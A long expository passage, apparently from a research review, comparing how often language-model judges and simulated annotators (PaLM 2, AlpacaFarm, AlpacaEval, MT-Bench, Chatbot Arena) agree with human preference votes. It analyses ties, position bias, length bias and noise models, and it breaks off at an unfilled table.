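On summaries, the best and worst prompts differ by 8.2 points in agreement with human preferences, about half the gap between XS and L. Most of that difference comes from the one prompt with eight examples, which did worst. The other ten fall between 75.7% and 78.0%, a 2.3-point spread, smaller than the gap between S and L. Careful prompting would probably not bring a small labeler up to the level of a larger one, but nobody tested that directly, since the eleven prompts were tried only on L.

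On summaries, agreement fell as the number of solved examples in the prompt rose. To check whether they had picked poor examples, Lee and colleagues ran the Base prompt ten times with a different random example each time, and the best run only equaled the prompt with no example. They suspect that L could already do the task and that the examples interfered. Examples helped only on harmless dialogue, where they raised agreement by up to 2.7 points.

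Averaging over several rationales lowered L's agreement rate, though it had slightly improved Anthropic's labelers. Lee and colleagues had L write 16 rationales for each order of the summaries, at different temperatures (higher temperatures make a model choose less probable words more often). Agreement was 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and fell steadily to 72.8% at 1.0, compared with 78.0% for a single rationale at temperature 0. One of their examples suggests that errors in the rationales contributed to the drop. Two summaries described kittens with a parasite, and only the first named the disease, Giardia, but at a temperature of 1.0 the model praised the second for naming it. Lee and colleagues could not find a general pattern in such errors.

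L's best rates on dialogue were 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness, compared with 78.0% on summaries. Some of that gap probably comes from the confidence filter, which covered only summaries, and some from the raters, since Anthropic did not select its crowdworkers for agreement with anyone. The best prompt also differed by task. Lee and colleagues chose each one using the same pairs on which they reported its rate, which slightly inflates the best figures. With margins of about 1.5 points, many differences between prompts on dialogue could be noise.

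### Training on a small labeler's choices

A labeler's agreement rate matters in practice if it affects the model trained on its labels. Lee and colleagues started from a PaLM 2 XS that had learned to summarize from Reddit users' own summaries. They trained one version of it further by reinforcement learning with labels from L, and another with labels from XS, a model of its own size. Human evaluators preferred the L-trained version's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the XS-trained version's 68% of the time. The XS labels agreed with people 15 percentage points less often than the L labels, and the model trained on them had a win rate 3 points lower.

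The test for a difference between these win rates gave p = 0.07, which means that two equally good policies would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant. This does not prove that the policies are equal, because the plausible range for the difference is roughly zero to 6 points.

Reinforcement learning made the summaries longer, and evaluators tended to prefer longer ones. When Lee and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the win rates for summaries of equal length, the estimate was 59% for both policies.

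Two things could explain why such different labelers produced such similar policies. When XS chose by position, its averaged probabilities for the two summaries are both close to 0.5, so the reward model learns to score them about equally, which does less harm than a confident wrong answer. Errors in individual labels also partly cancel out over a large dataset. The reward model trained on XS's labels was still less accurate, matching held-out human choices on 66.4% of pairs, against 74.2% for the one trained on L's labels.

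The win rate against a weak starting model may also not be sensitive enough to show how much better labels help. In a second comparison, Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels that L produced with the Base prompt (76.1% agreement) and another on labels it produced with the Detailed prompt and reasoning (78.0%). Evaluators who compared the two policies' summaries side by side preferred the second policy's 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Against the starting model, the policies won 63% and 67% of the time, respectively. A 2-point gain in agreement therefore came with about as large a gain in win rate as the 15-point gain from XS to L. The 67% is also 4 points below the 71% win rate for the same labeler and prompt in the main experiment. If one setup's win rate can vary that much between rounds, a 3-point gap between two setups is weak evidence that one is better.

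XS did better when it scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning than when it compared pairs to train a reward model. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability XS gave each one. The resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time, and evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the policy trained on XS's pairwise labels 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the reward model, which adds its own errors and goes out of date as the policy changes. Scoring one summary at a time also removes position bias, which may matter most for XS because it had chosen by position on more than half of its pairs.

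## AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators built on three OpenAI models

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which researchers could develop training methods on cheap AI labels before repeating the work with human ones. Unlike Lee and colleagues, who wanted a labeler that matched human raters as often as possible, they also wanted labelers that disagreed with one another about as much as people do. They used 13 "simulated annotators", each a prompt running on one of three OpenAI models. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a fourth person and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt.

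OpenAI has not published the size of any of the three models. Davinci003 and ChatGPT belong to its GPT-3.5 generation and GPT-4 belongs to the next, so the models can only be ordered by generation, and any conclusion about size is a guess.

### The thirteen annotators

Five of the annotators run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Annotators that share a model differ mostly in their prompts, which vary in the number of solved examples, the answer format and the number of pairs per prompt. One GPT-4 prompt favors longer responses and another favors shorter ones. All 13 annotators sample at a temperature of 1.0, so an annotator can choose differently when it sees the same pair again.

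Dubois and colleagues noticed that simulated annotators often preferred whichever response came first, so they put the two responses in random order. This takes half as many queries as order swapping because the model reads each pair once, but it turns the position bias into noise instead of removing it. If an annotator picks the first response on 20% of pairs regardless of content, random ordering makes its label on those pairs a coin flip. Neither response benefits on average, but the noise still lowers the agreement rate.

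Solved examples make a prompt long and expensive, so GPT-4 received up to five pairs at once to spread the cost of the examples. In development, batches of 20 worked almost as well. ChatGPT was harder to use because it was sensitive to the format of the prompt and often declined to choose, answering that neither response was better. Dubois and colleagues lowered the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both", or had ChatGPT fill in a fixed form with a short explanation and a true-or-false field.

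For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random. In practice, they replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, and half of those tosses happened to match what the annotator would have chosen. If A is the agreement rate before the flips, the rate afterwards is

0.75 · A + 0.25 · (1 − A) = 0.25 + 0.5 · A

so 65% falls to 57.5%. Because only half of the labels need a model, the flips also cut the price of 1,000 labels from $12 to $6. Human labels cost $300 per 1,000.

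### The raters and the results

The human annotators were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 who took a screening test of 25 pairs, Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, far less than the others' did. Dropping that worker raised GPT-4's measured agreement with the human annotators, though one worker in 16 can't have moved it much.

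Workers could mark a response as better or only slightly better, and they chose "slightly better" about 18% of the time. Dubois and colleagues counted these as ordinary preferences. Lee and colleagues had discarded such hesitant votes on summaries, which is one reason to expect lower agreement here. GPT-4's agreement rate of 65% to 68% is also lower than the rate of over 80% in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), but that figure comes from different questions and raters.

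The simulator agreed only modestly with people on single pairs of responses but very well on whole systems. When people and the simulator each ranked the same set of training methods and existing chatbots by how often their responses beat Davinci003's, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Random errors on single pairs cancel out over the 805 test instructions, but errors in a consistent direction remain. The simulator preferred GPT-4's responses to Davinci003's 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.8% for people, and it overrated ChatGPT by a similar margin. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favor responses from the model they run on, which may explain part of these gaps.

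### What 66% held-out agreement allows

The 66% is held-out annotator agreement, and a simple noise model shows how much room it leaves above it. Suppose that on every pair each rater independently picks the better response with the same probability r. A majority of three raters is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

m = r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

A fourth rater agrees with this majority if both are right or both are wrong:

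h = r · m + (1 − r)(1 − m)

With r = 0.74, the majority is right with probability m = 0.405 + 0.427 ≈ 0.83, and h = 0.616 + 0.044 = 0.66, which matches the observed rate. Under this model, raters are right about 74% of the time, and a perfect labeler would match the majority on about 83% of pairs, because the majority is wrong on the other 17%.

The same model converts a judge's agreement rate into an estimate of how often it picks the better response. A judge that is right on a share s of pairs matches the majority with probability

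0.17 + 0.66 · s

When a judge's accuracy rises by 3 points, its measured agreement therefore rises by only about 2 points. The best GPT-4 prompt's 68% agreement corresponds to being right about 77% of the time, slightly more often than a typical rater.

The 83% figure holds only if every pair is equally hard. Uneven difficulty lowers it, as it also does when the starting point is human-human agreement. For example, if raters are right 90% of the time on 42% of the pairs and guess on the rest, held-out agreement is still 66%, but a perfect labeler would match the majority on only 70% of pairs. If every pair were either unanimous or evenly split, a perfect labeler would match the majority on 66% of pairs, the same as a person.

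The best GPT-4 prompt's agreement could therefore be anywhere from 15 points below the highest attainable level to almost equal to it. More votes per pair would narrow this range.

### Random and consistent disagreement

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as a person did (65% versus 66%), but the two disagreed with the majority in different ways. Dubois and colleagues split disagreement into variance and bias, though neither term has quite its standard statistical meaning.

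Variance is how often one label from a source differs from the majority of three other labels from that source on the same pair. It was about 0.35 for people (one minus their held-out agreement), 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool, and 0.43 for the pool with flipped labels. The GPT-4 prompt ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all sampling randomness, so its remaining variance must come mostly from the order of the responses and the other pairs in the batch.

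Bias is how often the majority of four labels from a source differs from the majority of four human votes. It was 0.38 for the pool of simulated annotators, 0.35 for the same pool with random label flips, and 0.33 for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. Random flips can't bring a pool closer to human opinion, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.35 must be chance, and the GPT-4 prompt's lower bias may be partly chance too.

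The method compares people with themselves, so their bias is zero by definition, but a perfect labeler would show a bias of about 0.17 under the noise model above. This is because the majority of four votes, with ties broken at random, is right exactly as often as a majority of three. About half of the bias measured for GPT-4 could therefore be human error.

Dubois and colleagues cared about variance because of overoptimization. Training a chatbot to score higher with a reward model improves its responses up to a point, after which the chatbot exploits the reward model's mistakes and people like its responses less. Overoptimization occurred with labels from crowdworkers and from the noisy pool, but not with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt. A developer who relied on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

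AlpacaFarm also tested which kind of noise caused overoptimization. In a test that picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 responses, flipping labels caused it even with the single GPT-4 prompt, while using all 13 annotators without flipped labels did not. The paper uses a 25% flip rate because that was the lowest rate tested at which overoptimization appeared. The variety of models and prompts therefore contributed less to overoptimization than the design suggests.

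The noise that makes the simulator realistic also makes its labels worse for training a chatbot that people will use. The table shows how often crowdworkers preferred each chatbot's responses to Davinci003's.

| Source of the training labels | Preferred to Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 annotators | 43% |

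Stanford CRFM's announcement, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), calls this direct use of simulated labels brittle. The gap between the top two rows is only about two standard errors, and the evaluators came from the same pool of crowdworkers who labeled the training data, which favors the human-trained model. If the gap is real, the distribution of labeling errors probably explains it. A reward model can average out much of the random error in human votes, but it learns GPT-4's consistent departures from human taste as if they were correct. Two labelers with the same agreement rate can therefore differ in how useful their labels are for training.

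### Agreement by underlying model

Dubois and colleagues computed the agreement between each pair of the 13 annotators to find out what made them differ. The annotators formed three clusters, one for each OpenAI model, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt, even though two of the GPT-4 prompts gave opposite instructions about length. The clusters may exaggerate the effect of the model, because ChatGPT needed its own prompt formats. Still, adding a model will probably bring more variety to a panel of judges than rewriting a prompt.

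Dubois and colleagues plotted each annotator's agreement with people but didn't list the values in the text. Much of the same team published a table of agreement values for a follow-up project, *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). *AlpacaEval* ran the three models, and later others, on about 650 pairs of responses with four human votes each, and scored both people and judges against the majority of three votes. One response in every pair came from Davinci003.

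| Judge | Agreement with majority | Bias | Variance | Prefers longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 68.6% | 29.3% | 18.4% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.1% | 30.2% | 15.6% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 32.3% | 8.2% | 79% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 66.9% | 31.5% | 14.6% | 65% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4% | 30.2% | 19.3% | 60% |
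| One person | 65.7% | 0% | 34.3% | 64% |
| Claude | 65.3% | 32.4% | 18.5% | 66% |
| Davinci003, basic prompt | 64.1% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 70% |
| Always the longer response | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT, basic prompt | 57.3% | 39.4% | 34.1% | 59% |

The three rows marked "basic prompt" use essentially the same wording, so they isolate the effect of the model better than AlpacaFarm's own pool does. GPT-4 did best and ChatGPT worst. With 650 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so the gap between GPT-4 and Davinci003 could be chance, but ChatGPT's gap to either is too large to be. Under the equal-noise model, GPT-4 picks the better response about 75% of the time, Davinci003 about 71% and ChatGPT about 61%.

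Agreement rose with price. Labeling 1,000 pairs cost $12.50 with GPT-4, $8.70 with Davinci003 and $0.80 with ChatGPT. Agreement did not rise steadily with release date, since ChatGPT was newer than Davinci003 and did worse. If OpenAI's prices roughly reflected the cost of running each model, ChatGPT may have been the smallest of the three, and agreement would then rise with size, as it did for PaLM 2. But prices also depend on efficiency and commercial strategy, and ChatGPT may have done worse because its training as a conversational assistant made it more reluctant to take sides.

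ChatGPT disagreed with itself as often as people disagreed with one another, but this inconsistency (variance) explains less than a fifth of its gap to GPT-4. Taking the majority of four labels raises ChatGPT's agreement from 57.3% to 60.6%, which is 100% minus its bias, and GPT-4's from 66.9% to 68.5%. The gap narrows only from 9.6 points to 7.9, so most of it comes from consistent differences in judgment. Position bias seemed to account for most of the gap between PaLM 2 XS and the larger models. In AlpacaFarm, random ordering would have turned any position bias into variance, so position bias can't account for most of ChatGPT's gap.

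GPT-4's agreement rate also changed with its prompt. An earlier edition of *AlpacaEval* lists 71.0% for a version that had to return its choice through function calling, a structured output format. The same format raised ChatGPT from 57.2% to 60.0%. GPT-4 did worst, at 63.2%, with a prompt from LMSYS that asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each response, though the later edition lists that judge at 65.3%. The range across GPT-4 prompts is therefore 6 to 8 points, which is wider than the gap between GPT-4 and Davinci003 but narrower than the gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Agreement varied much less across most of the prompts for PaLM 2 L.

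The 71.0% result also gives some evidence about the highest agreement possible on these pairs. If raters were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, no judge could exceed 66% except by luck. The 71.0% is almost three standard errors above that, which makes this extreme case implausible, even though luck probably raised the figure because it is the best of many results. The limit could still be around 70%.

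### A shared taste for length

The crowdworkers and the simulated annotators shared some superficial preferences. Dubois and colleagues found that people chose the longer response 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. When only one response contained a list, people chose that response 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. This similarity was a success for the simulator, since chatbots trained on either kind of label would drift in the same direction. Chatbots trained in AlpacaFarm wrote much longer answers. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model named them in one sentence, while a version trained with reinforcement learning wrote a numbered list and explained each one.

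The preference for longer responses makes agreement rates harder to interpret. A rule that always picks the longer response matches the human majority on 62.2% of pairs, which is better than ChatGPT with the basic prompt and only 1.9 points below Davinci003. GPT-4's 66.9% is 4.7 points above this baseline, compared with 16.9 points above the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-4 did not reach 66.9% by favoring length alone, since it preferred longer responses about as often as people did.

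Some judges may have gained agreement by relying more on length. The GPT-4 version with the highest agreement, 71.0%, picked the longer response 75% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, compared with 64% for people. Li and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers preferred longer responses because of how the votes were collected, and noted that the workers often put style above factual accuracy. They recommended judges that prefer the longer response less than about 70% of the time, which excludes this GPT-4 version.

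The later judges in the table cost much less than the original GPT-4 but did not raise agreement. GPT-4 Turbo reached 68.1% at less than half the price. Llama 3 70B, the only model in the table with a published parameter count, reached 67.5% at $0.40 per 1,000 pairs, though it preferred the longer response 79% of the time. These agreement rates are within the margin of error of GPT-4's 69.2%. Agreement might have stopped rising because no judge can match the votes much more than 70% of the time, or because nobody had yet built one that predicted them much better. In January 2024, Li and colleagues made GPT-4 Turbo their default judge and began using its probabilities instead of a yes-or-no choice. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the project added GPT-4.1 as an option in August 2025, and scores from different judges are not comparable.

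## GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 as judges on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

On the AlpacaFarm pairs, no version of GPT-4 matched the human majority much more than 70% of the time. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues measured 85% to 87% for GPT-4 and concluded that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Their rate was higher partly because they left out every comparison that either GPT-4 or the human called a tie, and probably also because some of the chatbots they compared differed greatly in quality.

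Leaving out ties also nearly erases the gap in agreement with human preferences between GPT-4 and two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model. Size is only a plausible reason for the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never published parameter counts for these models. GPT-4 is probably larger than GPT-3.5, but Claude-v1's size relative to the other two is a guess.

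### Two sets of votes

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three open models with 13 billion parameters each. The six chatbots form 15 pairs, which gives 2,400 possible comparisons across 80 questions with two turns each.

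Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, judged at least 20 questions each and cast about 3,000 votes. They could call a tie but were told to do so sparingly. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that only 761 of the 2,400 comparisons had two or more votes, so all the evidence on human-human agreement comes from less than a third of the set.

When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said it was in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they wanted to change their vote. Zheng and colleagues don't state whether the agreement rates include the changed votes. If they do, the changes removed about a third of the disagreements. Even if they don't, repeatedly reading GPT-4's explanations may have led raters to apply its criteria to later questions.

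Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type any question, read answers from two chatbots and vote before seeing the chatbots' names. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 single-turn votes, from 2,114 internet addresses, out of the 30,000 collected in the site's first month. Nobody screened or paid the voters. Each conversation has only one vote, so human-human agreement can't be measured on the Arena, and the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is based only on MT-Bench.

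On both sets, the judge wrote a short explanation and then answered A, B or tie. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement twice, once with ties included and once using only comparisons where both the judge and the person picked a winner.

### GPT-4 and the graduate students

The table covers the first turn of MT-Bench. The last two columns are calculated from the others. For example, GPT-4 and a rater both named a winner in 859 of 1,343 comparisons and agreed on 85% of those, so they named the same winner in 54% of all comparisons.

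| Compared with a human rater | Agreement, ties kept | Agreement, ties dropped | Both named a winner | Same winner, share of all | Opposite winner, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 | 54% | 10% |
| GPT-4, scoring each answer alone | 60% | 85% | 739 of 1,280 | 49% | 9% |
| Claude-v1 | 54% | 85% | 648 of 1,341 | 41% | 7% |

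On the second turn, GPT-4 again agreed with raters on 66% and 85% of comparisons, while the raters agreed with each other on 67% and 82%.

GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Given that human rate, the highest agreement with humans that any judge could reach is between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4 is in the middle of that range. If every pair of answers divided raters in the same proportion, a typical rater would pick the more popular answer 89% of the time and GPT-4 would pick it about 94% of the time. GPT-4's 4-point lead is also less than two standard errors, even if the comparisons are treated as independent. They aren't, because the same votes appear in many of them.

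The 90% that Zheng and colleagues give as the upper limit, a single vote's agreement with the human majority, follows directly from human-human agreement when panels are small. If two raters agree, both match the majority. If they split, Zheng and colleagues credit each with half a match. Writing a for human-human agreement, the limit is

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

A panel of three with no ties gives the same result. Human-human rates of 63%, 81%, 67% and 82% give limits of 81.5%, 90.5%, 83.5% and 91%, close to the published 81%, 90%, 83% and 91%. The limit therefore adds almost no information beyond the human-human rate.

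Claude-v1 also reached 85% with ties dropped, although it was 12 points behind GPT-4 with ties kept. It contradicted raters less often than GPT-4 did because it picked a winner less often. Changing only the rating format had the same effect on GPT-4. When it graded each answer separately from 1 to 10 instead of comparing the two, equal scores became ties, so agreement fell from 66% to 60% with ties kept and didn't change with ties dropped.

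### Why the three judges look alike without ties

GPT-3.5 appears as a judge only in the Arena data.

| Judge, compared with Arena voters | Agreement, ties kept | Agreement, ties dropped | Both named a winner | Same winner, share of all | Opposite winner, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 | 55% | 8% |
| GPT-4, scoring each answer alone | 60% | 85% | 1,761 of 2,968 | 50% | 9% |
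| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 | 42% | 9% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 | 40% | 8% |

GPT-4's agreement with humans is 10 points higher than GPT-3.5's and 11 points higher than Claude-v1's when ties are kept, but only 4 and 3 points higher when ties are dropped. All three judges picked the opposite winner from the human on 8% or 9% of votes, but GPT-4 picked the same winner on 55%, GPT-3.5 on 42% and Claude-v1 on 40%. Where GPT-4 matched the human and a weaker judge did not, the weaker judge had usually declared a tie or reversed itself when the order of the answers changed. Dropping ties removes those votes from the weaker judge's record.

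Keeping ties also has a flaw, because a judge gets credit when it and a person both happen to declare a tie. By subtraction, shared ties make up about 9 points of GPT-4's 64%, but about 12 points of each weaker judge's rate.

A third way of counting avoids both problems. Take only the votes on which a person named a winner, and make the judge choose, with a coin flip wherever it had declared a tie. Let S be the share of all votes on which both named the same winner, O the share on which they named opposite winners, and D the share on which the person named a winner. The judge is right on S and on half of what remains of D, so its forced-choice agreement is

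F = (S + (D − S − O)/2)/D = 1/2 + (S − O)/(2D)

On MT-Bench, both raters named a winner in 66% of rater pairs, both called a tie in about 9%, and one did each in 24%. D, the share of individual votes that named a winner, is therefore 66 + 12 ≈ 79%. This puts forced-choice agreement at about 78% for GPT-4 and about 72% for Claude-v1, compared with 76% for a human rater who flipped a coin in place of each tie. By this measure, GPT-4 still does about as well as a person, but Claude-v1 no longer does.

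If Arena voters called ties as often as the students did, the formula gives GPT-4 80% and the other two judges 71% each. Zheng and colleagues don't give the Arena's tie rate, but the table limits its possible values, so GPT-4's lead over each of the other judges must be between 7 and 11 points.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Prometheus 2*, comparing various judges with MT-Bench's human votes. They excluded ties and made each judge pick a side. GPT-3.5 agreed with 69.4% of the votes and a later GPT-4, from November 2023, with 79.9%. This 10.5-point gap is more than twice the 4 points that Zheng and colleagues found on the Arena with ties dropped. The two studies used different models and votes, so the match with the coin-flip estimate is only approximate.

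Treating a judge's ties as coin flips probably understates how well it could choose between the tied responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested two methods on the same pairs of responses: scoring each response separately and comparing the two directly. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, and direct comparison tied on 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the study's reference ranking had a preference, direct comparison picked the reference's choice 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often tell apart responses it had scored equally.

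### Order and padding

Zheng and colleagues also tested judges on pairs designed to be hard. For each first-turn MT-Bench question, they had GPT-3.5 write two answers, which were so similar that even people sometimes couldn't rank them. Each judge compared the two answers in both orders, and the table shows how often its verdict stayed the same under each of five prompts. The second prompt changes the names of the two assistants, the third asks for two scores instead of a winner, the fourth drops most of the instructions, including the warning about position bias, and the fifth adds three solved examples.

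| Judge | Default | Renamed | Two scores | Short | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 62.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 51.2% | 55.0% | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 56.2% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 63.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.0% | 16.2% | 11.2% | not tested | not tested |

Under the default prompt, the order of the judges is clear. Claude-v1 chose the first answer both times on 75.0% of questions, GPT-3.5 on 50.0% and GPT-4 on 30.0%. Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot of 13 billion parameters and the only judge in the table with a published size, was the least consistent and often failed to give a verdict in a readable form. (After training on Arena votes it did much better.)

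The other columns make the ranking less certain. When the assistants were renamed, Claude-v1 became more consistent than GPT-3.5, because much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the prompt asked for two scores, GPT-3.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-4. With 80 questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to 11 points, so the small reversals may be chance, but Claude-v1's rise from 23.8% to 56.2% is too large to be explained that way.

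Consistency across orders was also a poor guide to agreement with people. The three examples raised GPT-4's consistency by 12.5 points and made each query four times as expensive, yet its agreement with the MT-Bench raters stayed about the same. In a breakdown by subject, verdicts stayed the same when the order changed on 86% of math and coding questions but only 36% of humanities questions, even though the judges made some of their plainest errors in math. One question asked for the total cost of a list of books. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when it solved the problem by itself. As a judge, it read a chatbot's wrong answer of $295, worked through the sum, reached $295 as well and declared that chatbot the winner. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written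 beforehand.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each on the same MT-Bench comparisons. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of them. Its agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.563, compared with 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B. These runs used random sampling. Developers can switch it off, but on a separate summarization task, doing so slightly lowered the judges' accuracy, while taking the majority verdict of three runs raised it.

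The judges differed most on a test of padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so that every point appeared twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%).

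The sample is small, but a difference of 19 answers out of 23 is too large to be luck. The tie-free agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to the judges, since they put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only 4 points apart on real votes. Ordinary chatbots rarely repeat a whole list, so the weakness lowers GPT-3.5's agreement only slightly on the Arena. It would matter much more in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot could learn to pad its answers.

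### Agreement and the distance between two chatbots

Zheng and colleagues calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of chatbots, excluding ties. When the two chatbots had similar win rates, GPT-4 and the raters picked the same winner about 70% of the time. Agreement rose steadily with the difference in win rates, to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. GPT-4's order consistency also rose with the difference, from 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1 to 73.8% for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chatbot training.

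A judge needs little skill to agree with people on unequal pairs. If people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's 90% of the time, a judge that always picks that chatbot, without reading the answers, agrees with them 90% of the time. For evenly matched chatbots, the same rule gets 50%. GPT-4's 70% on close pairs is therefore about 20 points better than this rule, while on the most unequal pairs it can be hardly better. Five of MT-Bench's 15 pairings include LLaMA-13B, which won no more than about 15% of its comparisons in any category. The average of 85% depends heavily on such pairings, and the same judge would have scored lower on a benchmark of evenly matched chatbots.

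*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found a similar trend in one judge's direct comparisons, with accuracy rising from 66.3% when the difference in quality was small, according to its reference, to 94.1% when it was large. Newer judges have had to compare responses that differ little in quality, since developers mostly compare strong models with each other.

Human raters presumably also agree less on close pairs, but Zheng and colleagues did not plot human-human agreement by pairing. Without that curve, the 70% could mean either that GPT-4 judges close pairs poorly or that the answers are so nearly equal in quality that no judge could do much better.

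### What became of the 80% claim

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, strong judges such as GPT-4 achieve "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". Both claims hold when ties are excluded. With ties included, GPT-4 agrees with humans on 64% to 66% of comparisons, and humans agree with each other on 63% to 67%.

Later papers have usually repeated the number or the conclusion without saying that ties were excluded. For example, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, cites the MT-Bench paper for strong judges reaching over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks, though it warns that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. Kim and colleagues cite the MT-Bench paper, along with other studies, for "high correlations with human evaluations",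 and *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same words. But the 85% and 87% figures are agreement rates, and a judge can correlate highly with people over whole systems while often disagreeing with them on single answers, as AlpacaFarm's simulator did.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior in AI systems, also makes this kind of argument. It checked its judge by having six people label whether responses violated a given rule. The judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* takes this as evidence that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another. The comparison is fair because both figures compare single votes with single votes. But with 180 judge-human comparisons and 90 human-human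 ones, it could easily miss a real difference of several points in either direction.

The original result may not generalize. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that MT-Bench has only 80 questions and calls for stricter checks before using judges for large-scale labeling. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared models with people on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied widely with the dataset, the property being judged and the expertise of the human raters. It recommends testing a judge against human labels for the task at hand before using it.

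### Later judges on the same votes

Zheng and colleagues released their votes, which let other researchers run newer judges on them. Haldar and Hockenmaier scored judges against the human majority on the 761 comparisons that had several votes, and they kept ties.

| Compared with the human votes | Accuracy against the majority | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 82.7% | 0.478 |
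| Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 0.426 |
| GPT-4 (2023 verdicts) | 67.1% | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 66.8% | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 0.239 |

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4 had in 2023. It also beat Llama 3.1, an older model with more than twice as many parameters, so age and training method mattered more than size here.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that GPT-4 agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, which seems to contradict the 2023 result. In the accuracy column, most of the contradiction comes from the human score. That score, 82.7%, is almost exactly what (1 + a)/2 gives for a human-human agreement rate a of 63% to 67%, so each rater was almost certainly scored against a majority that included the rater's own vote, an advantage the judges did not have. The alpha column shouldn't have this problem,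 and there the human raters still score 0.08 above GPT-4 and 0.05 above Qwen3-32B. Alpha treats a tie as halfway between the two possible winners and corrects for how often each rater uses each label, so it can rank judges differently from raw agreement. On this measure, GPT-4 did not quite reach the human level even in the data behind the original claim.

Tang and colleagues tested four strong commercial and open models of 2024 and 2025 on both sets of votes.

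| Judge | MT-Bench, ties kept | MT-Bench, ties dropped | Arena, ties kept | Arena, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
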